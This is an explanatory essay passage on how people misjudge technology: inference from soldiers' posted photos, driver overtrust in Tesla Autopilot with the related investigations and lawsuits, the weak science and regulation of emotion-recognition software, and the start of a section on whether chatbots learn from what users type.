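People are bad at predicting which texts are revealing. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Synthia Wang and colleagues asked 240 Americans what a model could infer from short texts, and the participants did little better than chance. Like the wearers of fitness trackers, they had trouble predicting what someone else could work out from information they could see in full.

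The Pentagon's rules still address only part of the problem. The 2018 order restricts location features, so it does not cover a photograph taken with those features off. GAO noted in a 2025 audit that AI can make it faster and easier to combine scattered data into a profile. The Pentagon fully accepted 11 of the audit's 12 recommendations on policy, training and security assessments. In January 2025, the Justice Department restricted bulk sales of sensitive personal data to certain countries, but this does not help when people publish the information themselves.

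Commanders in the Middle East have considered a blunter measure, taking troops' phones away. In July 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, warned in an internal letter that Iran was using photographs and videos posted online to assess its strikes almost in real time. Some troops in Jordan learned that they might have to surrender their phones, according to Daily Wire's *Iran's Latest Weapon* (2026). Losing their phones would stop troops from posting pictures that either an AI model or a human analyst could study, but it would also cut them off from their families.

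## Drivers who believed that Tesla's Autopilot could watch the road for them

Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Many Tesla drivers overestimated how well their cars would respond to obstacles, and some hit vehicles that had been in plain view for several seconds. Regulators and courts have had to decide how much responsibility Tesla bears for this false belief, which its own manual contradicts.

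### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes Autopilot's two features in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from a vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Tesla also sells a more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which responds to traffic signals as well but is still driver assistance, despite its name.

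Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when it began moving to cameras alone. To avoid an obstacle, the software has to recognise it in the images, work out that it is in the car's path and brake. A failure at any step looks the same to the driver, because the car keeps going.

The car can measure the driver's attention only indirectly. In 2019 it checked for a slight turning force on the steering wheel, and if it detected none, it showed a message and then sounded chimes. A driver who ignored enough of these warnings got a "strikeout", which switched Autopilot off. But a driver can pass the steering check by resting a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. Later models also have a camera facing the driver.

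The Society of Automotive Engineers ranks automated driving from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5, where the car does everything. Autopilot is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it constantly and remains responsible for what the car does.

### Why a reliable system is hard to supervise

Supervising Autopilot means watching for a rare event with little to do in between, which people do badly. The car's good record also makes it seem safer to look away. Suppose that the system fails to respond to a hazard once every 10,000 miles on average, and that someone drives 1,000 miles a month with it switched on. The probability that they see no failure in three months is

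(1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.74

About three in four such drivers would therefore have no failures in their first three months. But 3,000 miles without a failure is weak evidence of reliability. As a rule of thumb, n miles without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates higher than 3 in n. These drivers could rule out only rates higher than one failure per 1,000 miles, and even that rate would be terrible for a car driving unsupervised. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so nobody can learn from their own commute whether a car is as safe as an ordinary driver.

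Careful drivers learn even less about the system's limits, because they brake before finding out whether the car would have done so.

### What drivers think the car can do

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested whether a system's name affects what people think they can safely do while using it. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) describes a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers. Interviewers asked about five Level 2 systems: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPILOT Assist. According to InsideEVs' *IIHS*, each person heard two of the names, chosen at random, without the manufacturers' names.

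Digital Trends reports that 48% of survey respondents thought they could safely take both hands off the wheel while using Autopilot. The next highest figure was 33%, for ProPILOT Assist. Six per cent thought they could safely doze off with Autopilot on.

Each respondent was asked about two names, so about 800 people judged each system, and chance would very rarely produce a 15-point gap between groups of that size. Because the interviewers assigned the names at random, the gap is good evidence that the name mattered. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from the word itself, since some respondents would have known Autopilot from the news. The answers also erred in both directions. More people thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot than with General Motors' Super Cruise, although of the two only Super Cruise allowed hands-free driving, in the right conditions.

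Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of its owners. A later IIHS survey did ask owners. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024), in *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, questioned 200 regular users of Super Cruise, 202 of ProPILOT Assist and 202 of Autopilot. All three groups were more likely to do things unrelated to driving, such as eating or texting, with the system on. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) gives the shares who were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving:

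| System | Comfortable treating the car as self-driving |
|---|---|
| Super Cruise | 53% |
| Autopilot | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 12% |

The difference between Super Cruise and Autopilot users is only slightly larger than chance could explain in samples this small, but ProPILOT Assist users clearly differ from both. If names alone determined trust, Autopilot users should have been the most relaxed. Super Cruise users may have trusted their system more because it let them drive hands-free, or the cars may have attracted different buyers.

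These people used their systems regularly, so inexperience can't explain their confidence. Many had also been given a direct reason to doubt the system. According to Fierce Sensors' *Many US drivers treat their partially automated cars as fully self-driving*, 40% of Autopilot and Super Cruise users said the system had at some point switched off while they were driving and would not come back on. But the researchers surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether confidence had grown with use. Drivers who trusted the system from the start may have used it more. Following new owners from their first week would better test whether use builds confidence.

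Drivers may also learn from experience to leave the steering to the car. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* compared systems that share the steering with systems that don't. Ford's and Nissan's systems stay on when the driver makes a small correction within the lane, whereas Autopilot and Super Cruise stop steering. NHTSA found that Autopilot also resisted the driver's attempts to steer. A driver who has to overcome that resistance and then switch the system back on has a reason not to intervene next time.

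### The federal investigation

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas hit emergency vehicles that had stopped at earlier accidents. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes the findings as of June 2022. In crashes with video, the emergency workers or their vehicles were visible for an average of eight seconds before the impact. In 11 crashes, the driver took no evasive action in the last two to five seconds, although the car had detected hands on the wheel. Four of these cars had not warned the driver to pay attention.

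By August 2023 the agency had reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was at first alleged to have been on. It set aside 489, mostly because another driver was at fault, Autopilot had been off or there was too little data. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something in its path
- 145 in which the car lost grip, for example on a wet road
- 111 in which the driver switched off Autosteer by accident, usually by turning the wheel, and the car left the road

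Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal and killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that an attentive driver would have seen the hazard for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could measure this, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 82% of the 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

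These drivers had satisfied the car's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that the checks were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving and was so easy to switch on, and it called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with such a system. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control. Competitors used words such as "assist" or "team".

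The agency found that a driver could meet Tesla's requirements without paying attention. It did not establish whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. Because the agency studied crashes, its figures leave out drivers who looked up in time, and people without Autopilot also drive into things they should have seen.

### A recall by software

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot that it had built for the US market, just over two million. It acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla sent the cars a software update over the internet that made the warnings more prominent. The update also added checks when drivers used Autosteer off major highways or approached traffic signals, according to a Tesla description quoted by Teslarati. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would lose access to Autosteer.

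NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, received the software update. This is an excellent completion rate, but it does not measure whether drivers became more attentive.

On 25 April 2024, the day NHTSA closed its original investigation, it opened an inquiry into whether the recall remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. When the agency covered the driver-facing camera, it found that the update made no difference to when warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). The 20 crashes don't prove that the recall failed, since a remedy could prevent many crashes without preventing all of them. The camera test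 is stronger evidence of a gap in the remedy, because any driver can put tape over the lens. The inquiry appears to be still open as of late 2026.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving crashes in glare, dust and other conditions that make it hard for cameras to see. The software is supposed to detect when its cameras can't see well and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes reviewed, it either did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla told the agency that a newer version of this warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents, one of which was fatal. Tesla had also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a new technique eliminated the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

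In March 2026 the agency upgraded this inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to the electric-car news site Electrek, which counted two other open inquiries into Full Self-Driving, one on traffic violations and one on gaps in crash reporting. A driver who watches the road only when the car gives an alert is at risk in these conditions, because the alert may not come in time.

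### What George McGee believed

Investigators can rarely find out what a driver believed before a crash, but George McGee, who killed a woman in a 2019 crash in Florida, later testified about what he had expected his car to do. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the evidence as it stood before the trial.

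McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road near Key Largo. The cruise control limited the car to 45 mph away from highways, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

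McGee agreed that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, which at 62 mph is 11 seconds of warning. The car had detected the stop sign, the parked Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound an alert. About a minute earlier, it had displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The next message came 1.65 seconds before the crash, when Autopilot switched itself off.

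McGee testified that he knew his Tesla was not self-driving and that noticing stop signs was his job. He also thought that if there was a parked car ahead, the Tesla "would stop and not hit it". These beliefs are compatible, because a person can accept responsibility for a task and still expect a machine to do it. The car could detect a parked vehicle, as he believed, but he wrongly assumed that it would always act on what it detected.

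It is less clear where McGee got this idea. A Tesla commercial had claimed that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", but there is no evidence that he saw it. He said his beliefs came from information in the car and that he had probably watched videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. This suggests that marketing played some part but does not prove it was the main cause.

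He had also had many chances to correct the belief. In the three months he owned the car, he got 23 strikeouts for inattention, including one on his final drive. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift into park and back into drive, and resume using Autopilot. He may even have learned from the warnings that ignoring them delayed him only a few seconds.

### The verdict and the appeal

Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. According to Quimbee, they alleged three defects: drivers could turn Autopilot back on immediately after a strikeout, it would run on roads it was not designed for, and it neither warned McGee nor braked. Tesla asked the judge, Beth Bloom, to decide the case without a jury. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that she refused on the main claims about the car's design.

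In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Bloom upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

Tesla appealed the verdict. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would cut the total to about $172 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief for Tesla the same month, lists the appeal as pending.

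The verdict concerns one crash and a 2019 car, and another jury could weigh the same facts differently. It matters because the jury held that a driver can be mostly at fault for relying on a machine while its maker is also at fault for making that reliance easy. The people hurt by McGee's mistake were bystanders, and a warning on his screen could have protected them only if he had acted on it.

### The names in California

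California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its use of the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in marketing. In December 2025 the department found the marketing misleading and threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars in the state, but gave the company time to change its advertising. Tesla, which had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California. By February 2026 it had avoided a sales suspension, according to Claims Journal (2026).

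As in the Active Listening case, the regulator could act on a misleading claim without showing that it had caused a particular injury, which made the case easier to bring than the Florida lawsuit. But the resulting change was to Tesla's advertising, and an owner who already trusted Autopilot would have noticed no difference in the car.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues that it tells drivers the truth. Owners have to enable Autosteer on the touchscreen before they first use it, and each time they switch it on, a message tells them to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The manual has several pages of warnings. In a letter to NHTSA, Tesla claimed that Autopilot had "the most robust set of warnings" against misuse the car industry had ever deployed. Mary Cummings, an engineering professor who testified for the families, told the jury she had seen no evidence for this, according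 to Expert Witness Profiler's *Autopilot Misuse Went Unchecked by Tesla, Expert Claims*.

The number of warnings is a poor measure of whether they work. McGee had received dozens by the time he crashed, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout. The manual also told drivers to use Autosteer only on highways and limited-access roads, but the car let them switch it on elsewhere. Many people would reasonably conclude that the warning was a formality.

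Tesla's argument about causation is better. In its post-trial motion, Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. He had overridden the speed limit, and the families' own experts accepted that he might have dropped his phone and crashed in a car without Autopilot. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without it. In another case, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a driver who crashed into a house in Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down. But an accident can have more than one cause, and McGee testified that he expected his Tesla to stop.

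The company also publishes figures showing that its cars travel further between crashes with Autopilot on than without it. It mostly counts crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off, and NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags. Leaving out minor crashes need not distort the comparison if Tesla leaves out the same share with and without Autopilot. A bigger problem is that people use Autopilot mainly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose that:

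- cars crash once every 4 million miles on highways and once every million miles elsewhere, with or without Autopilot
- 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, compared with 30% of other miles

The crash rates per million miles are then

with Autopilot: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325

without Autopilot: 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.775

In this example, Autopilot would seem to make driving more than twice as safe, although it has no effect. A fair comparison would match the type of road, the weather, the age of the car and the driver.

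Crash counts are no better as evidence against Tesla. Lambert (2026) found a record 236 reported crashes involving Autopilot or Full Self-Driving in July 2026, four of them fatal, in *Tesla's record month*. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) added three more fatal crashes from federal filings in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. But a total can rise because more people are using the systems, and NHTSA set aside about half of the crashes in its own review. The public cannot sort the new crashes in the same way because the published records are heavily redacted.

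Tesla has the data for a much better comparison, but it has not always been open with its records. In October 2025 Bloom penalised the company for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the families did not exist.

### Changing the name, monitoring the driver or limiting the roads

A more modest name is easy to adopt and should help people who have never used the system, since they have little other information about it. It is unlikely to help regular users much. McGee already knew that Autopilot did not make his car self-driving, and Super Cruise users were at least as willing as Autopilot users to treat their cars as self-driving, despite the less suggestive name.

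Driver monitoring can work even if the driver still believes that Autopilot can watch the road. It has to measure where the driver is looking, because a hand on the wheel reveals little about attention. It also has to be hard to defeat. A car could refuse to start Autopilot while something covers the camera, and could keep it off for the rest of the day after a strikeout, even if the driver repeatedly shifts into park. Drivers may take silence from the monitor as a sign that all is well, so the car would also need to warn them about its own limits, which Full Self-Driving failed to do in glare.

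A third approach is to stop the system from running on roads it was not designed for. Tesla could probably have done this in 2019, since the car already applied a 45 mph limit to Autopilot on roads that were not highways. Autopilot would have been unavailable on Card Sound Road, and McGee could not have counted on it to stop. A rule that excluded roads with cross traffic would also have made it unavailable on the rural highway in Virginia where a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path in July 2023. On such roads, customers would lose a feature they like, and any crashes that Autopilot now prevents would occur. The families' experts conceded that such a restriction would not have stopped McGee from speeding.

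Limiting Autopilot to certain roads does not protect a driver who looks away on a motorway, where the system is meant to run and where a stationary fire engine may be blocking the lane. To protect that driver, the car must detect their inattention early enough for them to look up and brake.

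## Employers, schools and border agencies that bought software to read emotions

Emotion recognition software infers what a person feels from camera images or voice recordings. Companies have sold it to help choose between job applicants and to monitor pupils in class, and the European Union funded a trial of a related system meant to detect lies at borders. These uses depend on the assumption that a face or voice reveals feelings reliably enough for software to read them, which overestimates what the software can do. The EU has since banned most uses of emotion recognition at work and in education, partly because the science is weak and partly because such monitoring would be intrusive even if it worked.

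### From a face to a label

The software finds the face in each video frame, then measures features such as the height of the brows and the angle of the mouth. For a voice, it measures pitch, loudness and speed. Developers train the software on thousands of faces or recordings that human raters have labelled "angry", "sad" and so on, so that its output matches those labels. Newer vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text, learn mostly from general data, but researchers still judge them against human ratings.

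Suppose the software gives a job applicant a score of 0.8 for anger. The score means roughly that a rater would probably call her face angry, which is different from an 80% chance that she is angry. She may be concentrating or squinting at a bright screen. If the raters in a test also mistake her expression for anger, the test counts the software's answer as correct.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that researchers often describe mere agreement between observers as accuracy. The problem is hard to avoid because no known bodily measurement reliably identifies a particular emotion. Most studies therefore ask people how they feel, but people can be unaware of an emotion or unable to describe it.

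### What a face reveals

Barrett and her co-authors reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. Preschool posters teach this view. US agencies trained FBI agents and airport security officers to look for such expressions to stop terrorists. Microsoft told customers of its emotion software that feelings such as anger and contempt were "universally communicated with particular facial expressions".

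The review's key figures come from a statistical summary of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. On average, people made the expected face in only 19% of emotional episodes, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and a measure of the emotion averaged 0.32, so the two shared about 10% of their variation. Software that relied on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most episodes of it. The studies rarely reported how often people scowl when they are not angry, so nobody could use them to calculate how many scowls are false alarms.

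In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 33 of 174 produced the smile that psychologists associate with real happiness. Interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than the winners' own reports of how happy they were.

Faces can also mislead when seen out of context. *Context Reconsidered* uses a photograph of the tennis player Serena Williams in which her expression means something very different once the viewer learns that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. EPIC, a US privacy campaign group, says that people often hide their feelings on purpose, for example by looking calm or amused to avoid a conflict when they are angry.

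Other psychologists defend the idea that people across cultures express emotions with similar faces. When Barrett criticised it in the New York Times, Keltner, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, replied with a co-author that she had misdescribed both Darwin's theory and the research that followed it. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces* cites a study across 27 countries in which people largely agreed on which of six emotions matched each expression. In 2021 Alan Cowen, Keltner and others used a neural network to score expressions in six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of expression tended to appear in similar situations, such as weddings or sporting events, around the world.

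The 27-country result is compatible with the 19% figure. Most people can tell that a mime with a turned-down mouth is meant to be sad, even though few sad people look like that. The video study is harder to reconcile with Barrett's view because it looked at expressions in everyday situations, but it did not measure what anyone in the videos felt. Later studies also found more variation than the common view allows. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence that people in a semi-nomadic Tanzanian community read emotions from faces in the supposedly universal way. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* examined photographs of actors portraying 13 emotions and found moderately consistent expressions only for fear, happiness and surprise.

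The two sides disagree less than their arguments suggest. Barrett and her co-authors accept that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, and their opponents need not claim that every angry person scowls. The strength of the association matters more than whether it exists everywhere when judging an individual applicant or traveller, and 19% is far too low for that.

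### Better models, measured against the same raters

AI models have become much better at labelling faces since 2019. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, tested eleven models on 2,500 computer-generated portraits. Four psychology experts had rated each portrait for 40 emotions, from 0 (absent) to 7. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and concentrated on the five emotions on which the experts agreed most:

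| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.468 |
| Models' written ratings with an individual expert | 0.425 |
| Models' probability of "yes" to one question per emotion, with an individual expert | 0.553 |

With the last method, each of the eleven models agreed with an expert more closely than a second expert did. Earlier tests had underestimated what such models could do because they required a long written list of ratings. But across all 40 emotions, agreement among the experts was only 0.202. For one portrait, the experts rated relief at 7, 0, 0 and 3. The people in the portraits do not exist, so they had no feelings for the experts or the models to detect.

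Results on real faces are mixed. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models recognised happiness more than 80% of the time but almost always missed contempt. On the harder sets of photographs, even the best models were right only about half the time. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) used recordings of actors and found that model and human ratings of an emotion's intensity correlated at 0.83, after correction for measurement noise. These models are at least a year old, and current ones probably do better.

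All of these tests compare models with raters, so none of them overturns the 2019 review. However, the new models could weaken one of the review's main objections. A model given the whole scene and the conversation has some of the context that a cropped face lacks, which might include the fact that Williams had just won. Its output would then be closer to a human observer's judgment, but human observers are also often wrong.

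### Why most alarms would be false

Even a system that usually gives the right answer can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 10,000 travellers pass through a border and 20 of them are lying about something important. The software flags 75% of liars and wrongly flags 25% of honest travellers. It then produces

20 × 0.75 = 15 correct alarms

9,980 × 0.25 = 2,495 false alarms

Only 15 of the 2,510 people flagged, or 0.6%, are lying, and the software misses five other liars. If it caught 95% of liars and wrongly flagged 5% of honest travellers, it would raise 19 correct alarms and 499 false ones, so 96% of alarms would still be false. For half of the alarms to be correct at that detection rate, the software could wrongly flag only about one honest traveller in 525.

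Most of the alarms are false because liars are rare in this example. If half of a company's applicants were nervous and the software detected nervousness with the same 75% accuracy, three quarters of its alarms would be correct. The company would still have to show that nervous applicants make worse employees.

A border agency could find out how many alarms were false by searching everyone the software flagged, but this would delay thousands of honest people. An employer has less chance of finding out, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed. The people it does hire may therefore seem to confirm that the software works.

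### Job interviews, classrooms and call centres

HireVue, an American company, sold employers software that scored job applicants on their words, voice and facial movements. Applicants recorded answers to set questions on a phone or computer, and employers used the scores to decide whom to consider further. The scores were meant to predict performance at work rather than identify feelings, but they relied on the idea that facial movements reveal something stable and relevant about a person.

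In 2019 EPIC asked the FTC to investigate HireVue. The Association for Psychological Science, which published the Barrett review, warned in *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (2019) that emotion-detection software might detect an applicant's facial movements but not their psychological meaning. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped using facial analysis, saying its own research had found that faces added little to what its software could predict from people's words. It continued to score what applicants said.

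If faces added so little, employers gained almost nothing from the feature before it was removed. Meanwhile, applicants worried about their expressions, and some may have been turned down for a job because of them. No public count of such rejections exists, partly because applicants could not tell what had lowered their scores.

In 2018 a secondary school in Hangzhou, China, installed cameras that scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds and classified their expressions as happy, upset, angry and so on. Pupils who are scanned have a reason to look attentive, which is easier than paying attention, so the scanning may make the measurements less meaningful.

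Microsoft dropped emotion recognition from its face analysis service in June 2022. New customers lost the feature at once, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. Its reasons included privacy and the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is and on whether inferences from facial expressions hold across regions and groups of people. Microsoft had earlier assured customers that facial expressions of emotion were universal. In October 2022 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, warned organisations about the same problems. It called emotion analysis technologies immature, said they might never work, and was particularly concerned about discrimination. The warning did not prohibit the software.

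In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop using AI to analyse emotions in recorded telephone calls. The authority found that the bank had broken several principles of the GDPR, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. It also held that the bank had to consider its employees separately from its customers, because employees depend on their employer and are less able to object. The EU later used similar reasoning in its ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

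### The lie detector at the border

From 2016 to 2019 the EU gave about €4.5 million to iBorderCtrl, a research project that included an automated lie detector. Travellers would sit at a webcam before their journey and answer questions from an animated border guard. Software would search their faces for tiny movements that its developers associated with lying, and a human guard would see the resulting risk score at the border. The project ran trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia.

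The developers had tested the lie detector on 32 people, some of whom they had told to lie, and reported an accuracy of about 75%. The border example uses this figure, but it is too uncertain to rely on. People who lie on instruction in an experiment risk very little, and honest travellers at a real border may be frightened. A test of 32 people is also too small to show much about how error rates differ between nationalities, which matters for software that would examine people from all over the world.

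Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked for documents about the project's results and its legal and ethical assessments. The EU agency that managed the funding refused to release many of them, citing the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved, and he sued in 2019. In December 2021 the EU's General Court annulled part of the refusal but let the agency withhold commercially sensitive information. Breyer appealed for wider access, and the Court of Justice rejected his appeal in September 2023.

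The litigation was about whether the public could examine a publicly funded system, and the courts allowed this only in part. They did not decide whether the lie detector worked or whether using it would be lawful. No border agency is known to have adopted iBorderCtrl, so the main cost was the research money. Secrecy would have been a more serious problem if guards had used the scores, because a traveller with a high score would have had little evidence to challenge it with.

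### What the EU banned

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited companies from selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Wolters Kluwer, Global Workplace Law and Policy, 2025) quotes the rule and notes that the original 2021 proposal did not include it.

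It covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets it. These guidelines are not binding, but companies and regulators are likely to follow them. Several of their distinctions matter in practice:

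- The ban applies to recruitment and probation as well as ordinary work, according to Human Resources Director's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.
- A call centre may not track its employees' emotions but may track its customers', as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* explains.
- Inferring emotions from written text is outside the ban, and so is detecting pain or fatigue, for example in a pilot.
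- Software may detect that a person is smiling but may not conclude that the person is happy, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

The exceptions are narrow. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the safety exception protects life and health but not property, so an employer could not rely on it to look for thieves. The medical exception does not cover general monitoring of stress or burnout.

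The EU AI Act's ban does not cover a lie detector like iBorderCtrl, because a border is neither a workplace nor a school for the traveller. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports that an anonymous EU civil servant criticised this gap. The Act treats emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, so suppliers and users must meet certain requirements. It is odd that the law protects employees more strictly than travellers who might be turned away at a border, especially as the power imbalance there is at least as great.

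Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share enforcement of the Act. No authority appears to have announced a case under the emotion ban. Companies may be obeying it, or regulators may not have looked for violations, since an applicant on a video call cannot see which software is analysing their face.

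In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended the Act but left this ban unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the amendment also delayed the requirements for high-risk systems, including emotion recognition outside the ban, until 2 December 2027.

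California adopted a similar rule for employers when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026 (Governor of California, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026). The law bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer or predict workers' emotions or to collect data from their nervous systems (Santiago, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, 2026). The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for a large company, although courts can also award punitive damages. The law's definition of surveillance includes workers' communications, so, unlike the EU ban, it seems to cover software that infers resentment from emails.

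### If the software improves

The European Commission's *Recital 44*, the official explanation that accompanies the EU's ban, gives two reasons for it. The first is the software's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had judged the evidence by the same three standards. The second is the intrusiveness of the systems, together with the imbalance of power at work and in education. A California Assembly committee analysis raised both objections, calling the practices addressed by a state bill "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable".

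The two reasons lead to different conclusions as the technology improves. If the only problem were that emotion recognition does not work, a regulator could allow any product that passed a suitable test. It would have to compare the software's output with how people say they feel, in real workplaces and across different groups, and report false alarms. Agreeing with human raters would not be enough, since the models tested by Hallmen and colleagues already do that for some emotions.

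The argument that emotion-reading software is intrusive becomes stronger as the software becomes more accurate. An employee can hide a low opinion of a manager by staying polite. Software that detected that opinion would reveal it to the manager, and the employee could rarely refuse the software without risking their job. The ban sets no accuracy threshold, so even a perfect system would remain illegal unless legislators changed the law.

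If software could reliably detect severe distress, it could help employees get support early. A permanent ban would block most of that help, because the guidelines exclude most monitoring of this kind. Legislators could later permit tools that employees chose for themselves and whose results only the employees could see, which would avoid much of the power imbalance. At present, employees lose little from the ban, because there is no good evidence that the software can help them in this way.

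The exemption for text is hard to defend on grounds of intrusion, because people often state their feelings in messages, and software that reads those messages may reveal more than a camera does. Permission to detect smiles leaves another gap, because a shop could count how often its assistants smile and base their pay on it without inferring that they are happy. Other laws, including the GDPR, may restrict both practices.

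The intrusiveness of emotion recognition is a better basis for a lasting ban than its inaccuracy, and the EU would do well to rely on that reason more openly. An employer who thinks the EU banned the software only because it fails may assume that a later, more accurate product is allowed.

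## Whether chatbots learn from what users type

Employers also have to decide what their staff may type into a chatbot. In spring 2023 engineers at Samsung Electronics pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT, and at the start of May the company banned such tools in one of its biggest divisions. ChatGPT could not have learned the code and repeated it to the next person who asked, as people commonly fear, because its weights do not change while people use it. But OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, stored users' chats and could train later models on them.

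### What Samsung feared

According to The Japan Times, Samsung's memo announcing the ban raised concerns that services such as ChatGPT and Google Bard stored data on outside servers, that Samsung would find it hard to retrieve and delete that data, and that other users might end up seeing it. In a survey of Samsung staff the month before, 65% of respondents thought AI tools posed a security risk.

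The concern about outside servers was correct, and Samsung also could not delete chats from an employee's personal account. Gordon (2023), in *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT*, reports that ChatGPT had gained a setting in April that stopped it from saving chats permanently, but that OpenAI still kept prompts for a while to check for abuse.

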